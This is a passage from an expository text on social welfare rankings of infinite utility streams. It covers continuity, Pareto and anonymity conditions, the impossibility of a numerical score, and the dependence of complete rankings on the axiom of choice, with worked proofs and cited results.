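The transfer principle and weak Pareto also conflict with continuity. Hara and colleagues prove this with the stream (1, ½, ¼, ⅛, …). Averaging its first two rewards gives (¾, ¾, ¼, ⅛, …), and averaging its first three gives (7/12, 7/12, 7/12, ⅛, …). Transfers from better-off to worse-off periods can produce each of these streams, so each is better than the original. But the first n rewards total less than 2, so their average is less than 2/n, and the averaged streams approach (0, 0, 0, …) in the largest-gap sense, just as the slices of Gale's cake shrank to nothing when evened out. By continuity, (0, 0, 0, …) is at least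 as good as the original stream. This contradicts weak Pareto, because the original is better in every period.

Hara and colleagues showed in their 2007 paper that the transfer principle conflicts with continuity even without a Pareto condition. For example, let a = (2, 1, 3, 0, 3, 0, …), and transfer ¼ from period 1 to period 2 to get b = (1¾, 1¼, 3, 0, 3, 0, …). By the transfer principle, b is better than a. Now transfer 0.0025 to period 1 from each of 100 later periods at 3, and transfer 0.0025 from period 2 to each of 100 periods at 0. All of these transfers go from better-off to worse-off periods, so the new stream is better than b. But it starts (2, 1, 2.9975, 0.0025, …) and never differs from a by more than 0.0025. Spreading the transfers over more periods brings it as close to a as we like. Continuity then implies that a is at least as good as b, which contradicts b being better than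 a.

The theorem requires only that no chain of strict preferences lead back to its starting point, so preferences need not be complete or transitive. Alcantud's *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* shows that the conflict persists under other conditions that strictly favour less inequality. The principle becomes compatible with continuity if it is weakened to require only that a transfer never make a stream worse. Hara and colleagues show that a continuous ranking can then also satisfy uniform Pareto, but not weak Pareto. One such ranking orders streams by the greatest lower bound of their rewards, which a transfer never reduces.

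### Choosing a sense of closeness

Lauwers objects that continuity is "manipulable", because its meaning depends on how one measures the distance between streams. The table compares four ways of measuring it. Under each, fewer sequences converge than under the one above it, so continuity is a weaker requirement.

| Sense of closeness | When a sequence of streams approaches a limit | Can a continuous ranking satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity? |
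|---|---|---|
| Period by period | The gap in each period, taken separately, shrinks to zero | No: a single postponed reward gives a contradiction |
| Largest gap (sup norm) | The largest gap in any period shrinks to zero | No, by Diamond's theorem |
| Total gap | The sum of the gaps over all periods shrinks to zero | Yes: the overtaking criterion is an example |
| Exact match | The streams eventually equal the limit | Yes: every ranking is continuous in this sense |

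Under the total-gap measure, the proof of Diamond's theorem fails because every Rₖ stays at distance 1 from y. The overtaking criterion is continuous in this sense, because changing a stream by a total of ε moves each running total of differences by at most ε. Lauwers reports that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that even a complete ranking can satisfy strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a very weak continuity requirement, though his proof doesn't give an explicit rule.

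The last row is less artificial than it looks. If rewards come in whole units, two different streams are always at least one unit apart, so under the sup norm too, a sequence of streams converges only if it eventually matches its limit exactly. Diamond's theorem therefore doesn't apply to streams of whole numbers. Lauwers considers it arguable that utility has a smallest unit.

Hara and colleagues defend the sup norm by showing how little of it their results need. For a transitive ranking that satisfies uniform Pareto, it is enough to assume continuity when the same amount is added to every period of a stream. Their reasoning also applies to x and y. Let y − δ be the stream y with every reward lowered by a small amount δ. Once 1/2ᵏ is less than δ, Rₖ is better than y − δ in every period, and Rₖ ties with x. Any transitive ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity therefore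 ranks y above x, but ranks x above y − δ, however small δ is. (To keep all rewards between 0 and 1, halve them, add ¼, and use a δ of at most ¼.)

To escape the theorem by changing the sense of closeness, a planner must therefore choose one in which y − δ does not approach y as δ shrinks to zero. The total-gap measure meets this condition, because lowering every reward by even a billionth produces an infinite total gap. Hara and colleagues point out that y − δ approaches y in every linear topology, meaning any sense of closeness under which adding and scaling streams are continuous. They take the robustness of their results as support for the wide use of the sup norm.

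### Rewards measured with small errors

A practical reason to want continuity is that nobody knows future rewards exactly. Suppose a planner ranks y above x using estimates that may be wrong by up to 0.001 in each period. The stream she estimates as y might really be y − 0.001, which is worse than x if her ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Reducing the possible error to a billionth doesn't help, because x is also better than y − 0.000000001. She therefore can't use her estimates to choose between the streams, however small the possible error.

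Random errors that are independent across periods don't cancel out reliably enough to help. Even when they average zero, their running total almost surely exceeds every bound in both directions. The true advantage of y over x is only 1, so applying the overtaking criterion to the estimates would leave the two streams unranked.

Under a continuous ranking, every strict preference has a margin of safety: if y is ranked above x, there is some δ > 0 such that every stream within δ of y is also ranked above x. A discontinuous ranking can have such margins for some pairs but not for others. For example, it can still place (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …) when errors in the rewards are no larger than 0.4, because the first stream remains better by at least 0.2 in every period. The margin can be missing when one stream's advantage is limited to a single period but the errors may continue for ever.

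### How much weight continuity deserves

Hara and colleagues (2006) call continuity a "technical axiom". Lauwers agrees that it is rather technical compared with strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and Basu and Mitra did not assume it in 2003. But Tjalling Koopmans, whose earlier work Diamond continued, argued that a small change in a prospect should not drastically alter its place in the ranking. Nakamura's *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2026) describes continuity and completeness as "not merely technical" but "normatively appealing", and perhaps essential for applied economics. Nakamura takes continuity to mean that an evaluation should be robust to small changes in each generation's utility.

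Nakamura therefore keeps continuity and weakens strong Pareto to uniform Pareto. These two conditions still ensure that a stream never ranks below another if it is no worse in any period. Suppose x is no worse than y in any period. Adding 0.1 to every reward in x, or 0.01, or 0.001, and so on, gives a sequence of streams that each rank above y by uniform Pareto. These streams approach x, so by continuity x is at least as good as y. However, x need not rank strictly above y, even if it is better in some periods.

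Comparing x with y − δ suggests that continuity is more than a technical convenience, but less appealing than it first seems. Choosing y − δ over x means accepting a loss of δ in every later period in return for a single gain of almost 1 now. If δ is 0.001, the losses exceed the gain after about a thousand periods and then grow without limit. However small δ is, a planner who adds up rewards and treats all periods alike has good reason to refuse, so she would not regard lowering every reward by δ as a small change.

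A continuous ranking that places y above x must rank this trade as an improvement for some small enough δ. The discounted sum does so. With β = 0.9, a permanent loss of δ lowers the sum by 10δ, so a gain of 1 now outweighs any permanent loss smaller than 0.1. A continuous ranking that never favours such a trade can't place y above x, so it gives no weight to the extra reward in period 1. The long-run average is an example. Sup-norm continuity is therefore less biased towards the present than period-by-period continuity, but it is not neutral about patience. Its appeal depends on the idea that a tiny loss in every period is a tiny loss overall, which is plausible for a finite number of periods but doubtful when the losses never end.

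## Why no single number can score the streams

A planner who rejects continuity for this reason avoids Diamond's theorem, but she still can't score every stream in a way that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra (2003) proved this in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* for all ranking functions, including discontinuous ones. Their proof needs only two possible rewards in each period, so it covers streams of zeros and ones, to which Diamond's theorem does not apply.

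A ranking function with both properties would need a separate interval of scores for each real number between 0 and 1, but the real line cannot contain that many non-overlapping intervals.

### The proof

The argument depends on a difference between rational numbers, or fractions, and real numbers. The fractions between 0 and 1 fit into a single list, for instance in order of denominator: ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾, ⅕, ⅖, ⅗, ⅘, and so on. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list contains all the real numbers between 0 and 1. A collection is called countable if it fits into a list and uncountable otherwise.

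Suppose that some ranking function satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

1. Match the first fraction on the list with period 1, the next with period 2, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in every period whose fraction is less than r, and a 0 in every other period. For example, x(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), because ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and ⅖ are less than 0.45 and the other five fractions above are not.
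2. If s is greater than r, then x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does. It also has infinitely many extra ones, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. For example, x(0.7) = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …).
3. Let z(r) be the stream x(r) with its first 0 raised to 1, so that z(0.45) = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). By strong Pareto, z(r) scores higher than x(r). The two scores are the ends of an interval.
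4. If s is greater than r, then x(s) scores higher than z(r). This follows from strong Pareto alone if x(s) has a 1 in the period where z(r) gained one, as x(0.7) does in period 1. But x(0.48) has a 0 in period 1. In that case, swap the 1 that z(0.45) has in period 1 with the 0 that it has in period 36. The fraction for period 36 is 5/11, which lies between 0.45 and 0.48, so x(0.48) has a 1 there. By finite anonymity, the swap does not change the score of z(0.45). After the swap, x(0.48) is nowhere lower and is still higher in infinitely many periods, so by strong Pareto it scores higher. The same kind of swap works for any r and s.
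5. The interval for s therefore lies entirely above the interval for r. Every interval contains a rational number, and since the intervals do not overlap, different values of r give different rational numbers. But there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many rational numbers, which is a contradiction.

The nested streams x(r) alone would not produce a contradiction, since their scores could rise smoothly with r. The contradiction arises because there must be a gap between the scores of x(r) and z(r) for every r, and anonymity prevents these gaps from overlapping. Under the discounted sum, they do overlap. With β = 0.9, the extra 1 in period 1 makes z(0.45) score 1 more than x(0.45). The streams x(0.45) and x(0.48) agree in the first 35 periods, and all later periods together have a weight of only about 0.25, so x(0.48) scores at most about 0.25 more than x(0.45). It therefore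 scores lower than z(0.45), even though it has infinitely many more ones.

The same streams show that no score can reproduce the overtaking criterion, even if the score may also rank pairs that overtaking leaves unranked. When s is greater than r, the lead of x(s)'s running total over z(r)'s grows without limit, so overtaking ranks x(s) higher without a swap. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no score preserves the overtaking criterion, however one defines closeness between streams.

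### Rankings without a score

Some familiar preferences lack a numerical score for the same reason. Suppose a buyer always prefers the larger of two flats and compares prices only when the sizes are equal. For each size, a cheap flat must score higher than an expensive one, so each size needs its own interval of scores. If size can be any real number in some range, there are uncountably many sizes and no score can work. The buyer can still choose between any two flats. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* points out that such lexicographic (dictionary-style) preferences can be described explicitly but have no numerical representation.

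Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, construct a ranking of streams along these lines. If the possible rewards are 1, 2 and 3, the comparison depends on the earliest period in which exactly one of the streams has a 1, and the other stream ranks higher. If the ones fall in the same periods, the same rule applies to the twos. This places (2, 2, 2, …) above (3, 1, 3, 3, …). The ranking is complete and satisfies strong Pareto, but no numerical score represents it. For any set of periods except the set of all periods, consider two streams with ones in exactly those periods, one with twos everywhere else and the other with threes. The stream with threes ranks higher, so each set of periods needs its own interval of scores, and there are uncountably many such sets.

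If the only rewards are 0 and 1, however, a score can reproduce the dictionary ranking of streams. The discounted sum with β = ⅓ does so, because a 1 in the first period where two streams differ outweighs ones in all later periods, which together are worth at most half as much. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto, so strong Pareto alone doesn't rule out a score for streams of zeros and ones, but strong Pareto and anonymity together do.

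Some complete rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but no numerical score can represent them. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) note in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* that a planner who adopts such a ranking can't use the usual methods of constrained maximisation to find the best policy. She also can't compare risky options by averaging the scores of their possible outcomes, as expected utility theory does.

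### Weaker Pareto conditions

A score may be possible if it doesn't have to rise with every improvement. Economists have studied a series of conditions between strong and uniform Pareto, each weaker than the one above it in the table. All of them apply only when no period gets worse. The last column gives the sets of possible one-period rewards for which a ranking function can satisfy both the condition and finite anonymity, excluding sets with a single reward.

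| Condition | Which periods must improve | Reward sets that allow a score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | At least one | None |
| Infinite Pareto | Infinitely many | None |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | Enough that their share of the first n periods exceeds some fixed positive level again and again | None |
| Lower asymptotic Pareto | Enough that this share eventually stays above some fixed positive level | Finite sets |
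| Density-one Pareto | Enough that this share approaches 100 per cent | Finite sets |
| Almost weak Pareto | All but finitely many | Sets that contain no copy of the integers' order |
| Weak Pareto | All | Sets that contain no copy of the integers' order |
| Uniform Pareto | All, by at least some fixed amount | Sets with a lower bound or an upper bound |

Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) showed in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that the conflict with anonymity remains even if we disregard improvements limited to finitely many periods. To adapt the proof above, we only need z(r) to exceed x(r) in infinitely many periods. For r = 0.45, we can form z(r) by taking the fractions 0.46, 0.451, 0.4501 and so on, which fall towards 0.45, and raising the reward x(r) gives in each of their periods from 0 to 1. For any s above 0.45, all but finitely many of these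 fractions are less than s, so x(s) already has a 1 in their periods. After finitely many swaps to handle the other periods, x(s) still exceeds z(r) in infinitely many periods.

Infinitely many periods can still be a tiny share of the whole. Dubey and colleagues therefore matched each fraction with a block of periods. The blocks end at periods 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and the nth block makes up 1 − 1/n of all periods up to its end. The fourth block contains 18 of the first 24 periods. If infinitely many blocks improve, the improved share of the first n periods repeatedly comes close to 100 per cent, although it may fall close to zero in between. The same proof then rules out a score for upper asymptotic Pareto, even with only two possible rewards.

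A score is possible if it only has to rise when the share of improved periods stays above some positive level. Dubey and colleagues credit Petri with an explicit formula for finite sets of rewards, published in 2019, and with a proof that no such formula exists for infinite sets. One simple example of such a score is the lower limit of the average reward over the first n periods. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1, and the improved share eventually stays above 10 per cent. The average gain stays above 0.1, so the lower limit rises by at least 0.1. The same argument works for any other finite set of rewards, because each gain is at least the smallest difference between two rewards. It can fail when there are infinitely many possible rewards, because the gains can shrink towards zero.

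Petri's impossibility proof left open whether infinite sets of rewards might allow a score that responds only when the share of improved periods approaches 100 per cent. In 2021 the same three economists proved in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* that such a score exists only for finite sets of rewards.

### Which rewards are compatible with weak Pareto

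For some infinite sets of rewards, a score can satisfy both weak Pareto and finite anonymity. If rewards are positive whole numbers, for example, each stream can be scored by its lowest reward. Suppose x has a higher reward than y in every period. The lowest reward in x occurs in some period, because every collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. In that period y has an even lower reward, so y has a lower score than x.

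This reasoning fails when rewards can be any number between 0 and 1, because a stream may approach its greatest lower bound without reaching it. The stream (1, ½, ⅓, …) gives a higher reward in every period than (½, ¼, ⅙, …), but both have a greatest lower bound of 0. No other ranking function works for this set of rewards either.

Dubey and Mitra (2011), in *On equitable social welfare functions satisfying the Weak Pareto Axiom*, found the exact dividing line. A ranking function that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity exists exactly when the set of possible rewards contains no copy of the integers' order. A copy is a chain of rewards that, like … < −2 < −1 < 0 < 1 < 2 < …, continues for ever both downwards and upwards. The spacing of the rewards makes no difference. Compare two sets:

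- The rewards …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, … fall towards 0 at one end and rise towards 1 at the other. They form a copy of the integers' order, so no score is possible.
- The rewards 0, ⅙, ¼, … rise towards ½, and the rewards 1, ⅚, ¾, … fall towards ½. Any selection from this set has a lowest or a highest member, so the set contains no copy. Here a score is possible, for instance the average of a stream's greatest lower bound and its least upper bound.

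No score can satisfy both weak Pareto and finite anonymity when rewards can take any value in an interval of real numbers, because every such interval contains a subset ordered like the integers.

To see why a copy is enough for the impossibility, suppose that every integer is a possible reward. Build x(r) from the same list of fractions as before, but replace its ones, in order, with 1, 2, 3, … and its zeros with −1, −2, −3, …. Then x(0.45) is (−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, 4, −4, −5, …) and x(0.7) is (1, 2, 3, 4, −1, 5, 6, 7, −2, …). Let z(r) be x(r) with 1 added to every reward, so weak Pareto ranks z(r) above x(r).

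If s is greater than r, more periods have positive rewards in x(s) than in x(r). The positive rewards therefore climb faster, the negative ones fall more slowly, and the lead of x(s) over x(r) grows without limit. From some date on, the lead is at least 2 in every period, so x(s) is also above z(r). Before then, z(r) may be level or ahead in finitely many periods. We can swap its rewards in those periods with very negative ones from later periods in which x(s) has a large positive reward. The rearranged z(r) is then worse than x(s) in every period, so x(s) scores higher than z(r) by finite anonymity and weak Pareto. This again requires uncountably many separate intervals. The proof uses only the order of the rewards, so it applies to any set of rewards ordered like the integers.

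Every improvement in this proof is at least 1, so the argument also rules out a score that satisfies uniform Pareto when rewards have neither a lower nor an upper bound. If rewards have a lower bound, a planner can satisfy uniform Pareto by scoring each stream by its greatest lower bound. If they have an upper bound, she can use the stream's least upper bound instead.

### Counting the worst periods

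Scoring streams by their lowest reward ties (1, 2, 2, 2, …) with (1, 3, 3, 3, …), although (1, 3, 3, 3, …) is better in every period after the first. Almost weak Pareto, a stronger condition than weak Pareto, rules out this tie. Dubey and Laguzzi proved in October 2026 that the two conditions allow a score for exactly the same sets of rewards.

One rule for whole-number rewards of 1 or more ranks the stream with fewer periods with a reward of 1 higher. If the counts are equal, the rule compares the number of twos, then threes, and so on. If the streams tie on all rewards below some value and both contain that value infinitely many times, the comparison stops and they tie overall. The streams (1, 2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 3, 3, 3, …) each have a single 1, but the first has infinitely many twos and the second has none, so the second ranks higher.

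This is another dictionary-style comparison, but it has a score because the counts are whole numbers. Dubey and Laguzzi use benchmarks such as "three ones, no twos, and infinitely many threes", in which finitely many counts come before an infinite one. Whenever one stream ranks above another, the better stream matches or beats some benchmark that the worse stream does not. There are only countably many benchmarks, so they can list them, give them the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and score each stream by the total weight of the benchmarks it matches or beats.

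When every reward is 0 or 1, the rule ranks streams with fewer zeros higher and treats all streams with infinitely many zeros as tied. A planner could give a stream with k zeros the score 1/(k + 1), and a stream with infinitely many zeros the score 0. Then (1, 1, 1, …) scores 1, (0, 1, 1, …) scores ½, and (0, 0, 1, 1, …) scores ⅓.

The rule depends only on how often each reward occurs, so it satisfies full anonymity as well as finite anonymity. The earlier example of a conflict between full anonymity and weak Pareto does not apply here, because its rewards, …, ⅕, ⅓, 1, 1½, 1¾, …, form a copy of the integers' order. Dubey and Laguzzi's rule is also stationary, since a shared first reward adds one to the same count in both streams. Scoring by the lowest reward is not stationary, because it ties (1, 2, 2, …) with (1, 3, 3, …) but ranks (3, 3, …) above (2, 2, …) once the shared 1 is removed.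 The theorem of Asheim and colleagues against stationary, anonymous ranking functions does not apply either. It assumes that the scores of constant streams have no jumps over some range of reward levels, and a set of rewards without a copy of the integers' order contains no such range.

These properties have serious drawbacks. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …) ties with (0, 0, 0, …), although half of its periods are better. A stream with zeros only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also ties with (0, 0, 0, …), although its share of bad periods shrinks towards zero. With larger whole numbers, (2, 2, 2, …) ranks above (1, 1000, 1000, …), because a single period at 1 outweighs any gain in all the later ones, and (1, 1000, 1, 1000, …) ties with (1, 1, 1, …).

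When rewards are only zeros and ones, a planner can remove some of these ties. Dubey and Laguzzi give a more general rule that also counts the ones, so that (1, 0, 0, …) ranks above (0, 0, 0, …). Two streams then tie only if they have equally many zeros and equally many ones, but this still ties all streams with infinitely many of both. A planner can also add the lower limit of the average reward to the score based on zeros. The combined score ranks (0, 1, 0, 1, …) above (0, 0, 0, …) and still ranks (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, …). However, it ties (0, 0, 0, …) with the stream that has ones only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Further additions can remove particular ties but never all of them, because the result of Crespo and colleagues implies that every score satisfying finite anonymity fails to rise after some change that improves infinitely many periods and makes none worse.

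## Complete rankings that exist but cannot be defined

A ranking can be complete without assigning each stream a numerical score, so Basu and Mitra's theorem does not rule out a complete ranking that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that such rankings exist. His proof doesn't describe any of them, and later results explain why. Nobody can write down a formula and prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it defines such a ranking.

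### Svensson's construction

Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, give a version of the proof that has three steps:

1. Put two streams in the same group if a finite rearrangement turns one into the other. The group of (1, 0, 0, …), for example, contains every stream with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.
2. Place one group above a different group if some stream in the first is nowhere lower than some stream in the second. This is the Suppes grading principle, applied to groups.
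3. Extend this incomplete order to a complete order of the groups, keeping every placement from step 2.

Each stream then takes the rank of its group. Finite anonymity holds because streams in the same group tie, and strong Pareto holds because improving a stream moves it to a higher group.

Step 2 never places two groups each above the other. If it did, some stream would be at least as high as one of its own finite rearrangements at every position, and higher at some position. This is impossible because a finite rearrangement doesn't change the total of the first N rewards once N is large enough, so the stream can't be higher at one position without being lower at another.

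Step 2 leaves many pairs of groups unranked, such as the groups of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because after any finite rearrangement each stream is still ahead in infinitely many periods. Suppose we place the first group above the second. By transitivity, every group at or above the first must then go above every group at or below the second. This can't contradict an earlier placement, since that would require the second group to have been at or above the first already. We can then move on to another unranked pair.

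This procedure cannot list all the pairs, because there are uncountably many groups. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a complete extension still exists. His theorem relies on the axiom of choice.

We could equally have ranked (0, 1, 0, 1, …) above (1, 0, 1, 0, …). Svensson's theorem therefore yields many complete rankings and gives no reason to prefer one to another. Lauwers concludes that the proof adds almost nothing to the debate over how to rank streams.

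### The axiom of choice

The axiom of choice, which Ernst Zermelo formulated in 1904, states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. The axiom is often unnecessary because a rule can specify the choices. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone with infinitely many pairs of shoes can pick the left shoe from each pair, but no such rule works for pairs of identical socks. The axiom implies that a selection of socks exists anyway, without specifying one.

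Szpilrajn's theorem needs the axiom of choice to settle all the unranked pairs at once. The usual proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom and implies that some extension of the original order cannot be extended further. This extension must be complete, because if any pair remained unranked, we could extend it again.

The axiom met considerable criticism at first, partly because it has strange consequences, such as that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into a ball of a different size. The axiom neither contradicts nor follows from the other standard axioms, known as the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms.

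Many proofs need only the axiom of dependent choice, which is weaker than the full axiom of choice. It allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. Zame (2007) writes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that almost all of formal economics and all of classical analysis need nothing stronger. For example, dependent choice is enough to prove that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

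### Deciding by horizons

The axiom of choice also yields complete rankings that look more like sums. In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (working paper 2009, journal version 2010), Lauwers compares the totals of two streams, x and y, over the first n periods for every n. Stream x ranks at least as high as y if the values of n for which x's total is at least as large as y's form a "decisive" set.

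The decisive sets must form a free ultrafilter. This means that for any set of horizons, either the set or its complement is decisive, but not both. The overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive, as is any set that contains a decisive one, and no finite set is decisive. These conditions make the ranking complete and transitive, and ensure that it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Sums in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers, also rely on a free ultrafilter.

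The running total of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is 1 more than that of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) at every odd horizon and equal to it at every even horizon. The first stream ranks higher if the odd horizons are decisive and the two tie if the even horizons are, but nothing about the streams determines which horizons should be decisive.

Either answer also violates stationarity, because adding a 0 in front of both streams moves the first stream's lead to the even horizons. This turns a strict preference into a tie, or a tie into a strict preference.

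### The conjecture and its confirmation

In 2003 Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. By an explicit description they meant one that avoids the axiom of choice "or similar contrivances". Economists and mathematicians have confirmed versions of the conjecture by showing that any such ranking would produce an irregular set, of a kind that dependent choice can't prove to exist:

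- Zame derived a non-measurable set, which has no well-defined length or probability because the best estimates from inside and outside the set disagree. He assumed weak Pareto for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, and strong Pareto for rewards of 0 and 1 only.
- Lauwers derived a non-Ramsey set. Such a set amounts to a way of colouring every infinite set of periods red or blue so that each one contains infinite subsets of both colours. He used rewards of 0 and 1 and infinite Pareto, which responds to improvements in infinitely many periods.
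- Ram Sewak Dubey (2011) also derived a non-Ramsey set, in an article on rankings that satisfy weak Pareto, and examined how the result depends on the possible rewards.
- Dubey and Laguzzi (2023), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, derived a set without the Baire property from several Pareto conditions. A set has this property if it differs only negligibly from an open set, meaning one in which finitely many rewards are always enough to confirm that a stream belongs. "Negligibly" here has a topological meaning that doesn't involve probability.

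When rewards are only 0 and 1, weak Pareto is too weak for such a result. It applies only to the comparison of (1, 1, 1, …) with (0, 0, 0, …), so a planner can satisfy it by ranking (1, 1, 1, …) first and treating all other streams as equal. Lauwers's infinite Pareto rules out this ranking. In 2020 Dubey and colleagues derived a non-Ramsey set from a condition weaker than infinite Pareto, which applies only if the share of improved periods repeatedly comes close to 100 per cent.

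Lauwers's proof turns a ranking of streams into a colouring of infinite sets of dates. Each set, such as {1, 3, 5, 7, …}, defines two streams that switch between 1 and 0 at its dates. The first stream's ones begin at the first date, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the second stream's ones begin at the second date, which gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …). The set is red if the second stream ranks higher, and blue otherwise. Removing the first date turns the first stream into the old second stream, and the second into the old first stream without its first block of ones. This always turns a red set blue. Turning a blue set red may require removing more dates, but every blue set has an infinite red subset. Every infinite set of dates therefore has infinite subsets of both colours.

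The name "non-Ramsey" comes from a theorem that Frank Ramsey proved in 1928, the year he published his article on saving. If someone colours every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for triples and for any fixed finite size. It fails for colourings of infinite subsets if the axiom of choice is true. Lauwers notes the tension between the non-Ramsey concept and Ramsey's refusal to discount.

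### A proof with coin flips

Zame's argument is easiest to follow for rewards of 0 and 1. We can generate a random stream by flipping a fair coin for each period, with heads giving 1 and tails 0. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and is measurable. Measurability means that if we generate two streams x and y independently, the probability that y ranks at least as high as x is well defined.

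The proof uses the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, under which an event has probability 0 or 1 if no finite rearrangement of the flips can affect whether it occurs. For example, no finite rearrangement can affect whether heads outnumber tails at infinitely many dates, and this event has probability 1. The law does not apply to the event that the first flip is heads, which has probability ½, because swapping the first two flips can change whether it occurs.

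1. Fix x. Finite rearrangements of y don't affect whether y ranks above x, so the probability that a random y ranks above x is 0 or 1.
2. Finite rearrangements of x don't affect this probability either. By the zero-one law, either almost every x has the value 0 or almost every x has the value 1. So for two random streams, the probability that y ranks above x is 0 or 1.
3. The streams x and y are generated in the same way, so the probability that x ranks above y is the same. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0. Since the ranking is complete, x and y tie with probability 1.
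4. It follows that some particular stream z ties with almost every random stream y. Let y′ be y with its first reward flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Because the coin is fair, y′ is just as random as y, so z also ties with y′ with probability 1.
5. Some y therefore exists for which both y and y′ tie with z. By transitivity, y ties with y′. But one of them is the other with an extra 1 in the first period, so strong Pareto ranks it higher. This is a contradiction, so the ranking is not measurable.

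For rewards between 0 and 1, Zame draws each reward uniformly and replaces the flip in step 4 with a rise in every period. For example, a random stream has a probability of about 0.58 of having rewards of at most ¾ in period 1, ⅞ in period 2, 15/16 in period 3, and so on. Raising the rewards of these streams by ⅛ in period 1, 1/16 in period 2, 1/32 in period 3, and so on keeps them below 1 and doesn't change the probability of any set of such streams. Some stream must therefore tie with a version of itself that is better in every period, which contradicts weak Pareto.

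The method also works when a preference for equality replaces the Pareto condition. Serafin (2024), in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice*, considers rankings that count a stream as improved whenever a worse-off period gains and a better-off one loses, whatever the amounts, provided that the worse-off period remains worse off. He proves that no ranking with this property and finite anonymity is measurable, even with only four possible rewards. He also shows that no such ranking has the Baire property, by replacing the probability theorem in his proof with its topological counterpart. However, if the existence of a certain very large infinite number is consistent with the standard axioms, such rankings can exist even where no free ultrafilter does.

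### From irregular sets to undefinable rankings

Zame turns his non-measurable set of pairs of streams into a non-measurable set of real numbers. He alternates the rewards of the two coin-flip streams in each pair to get one endless string of zeros and ones, then reads that string as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Whether non-measurable sets of real numbers exist depends on the axioms. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice hold and every set of real numbers is measurable. That model therefore contains no complete ranking with the properties that Zame assumes. By Svensson's theorem, such a ranking exists in every model that satisfies the full axiom of choice.

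The existence of such rankings is therefore independent of the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Zame compares this with Euclid's parallel postulate, which states that exactly one parallel to a line passes through each point outside it. Euclid's other postulates hold both in ordinary plane geometry, where the parallel postulate is true, and in hyperbolic geometry, where more than one parallel passes through each such point, so the parallel postulate can be neither proved nor refuted from the others.

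The assumption behind the independence result depends on which kind of irregular set is used. As Greinecker and Nielsen explain, Solovay's model requires an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms can't prove it exists. Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that a model in which every set of real numbers has the Baire property doesn't require one. Dubey and Laguzzi's result therefore establishes the independence on a weaker assumption than Zame's. Nobody yet knows how strong an assumption is needed for the Ramsey property. The 2020 version of *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* adds that the rankings need strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable and non-Ramsey sets do.

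Proving that a ranking requires the axiom of choice doesn't prove that no formula defines it. To show this as well, Zame uses another of Solovay's models, in which the full axiom of choice holds and non-measurable sets exist, but no formula defines such a set. This is true even of formulas that refer to an arbitrary real number, whose infinitely many digits could encode an endless table of instructions. So for any formula proposed to define a complete ranking, the standard axioms can't prove that the ranking satisfies finite anonymity and the relevant Pareto condition.

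Some formula might still define such a ranking. Kurt Gödel described an additional axiom under which a single formula orders the real numbers so that every non-empty set of them has a first member. We can use that order to make every choice in the proof of Szpilrajn's theorem, so under this axiom a formula would define a complete ranking. But the standard axioms don't imply Gödel's axiom, and many set theorists doubt that it is true.

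### Nearly every pair can be ranked strictly

Zame also claimed, in the first theorem of his article, that any strict preference that ignores finite rearrangements leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict ranking, whether or not the preference is measurable. Greinecker and Nielsen showed that this is false.

Their counterexample is the three-step construction above. Svensson's original version may tie streams from different groups when it completes the order, but Greinecker and Nielsen rank every two groups strictly, so two streams tie only if a finite rearrangement turns one into the other. A stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, and a random stream has probability 0 of being any particular one. Almost every pair of random streams therefore has a strict ranking.

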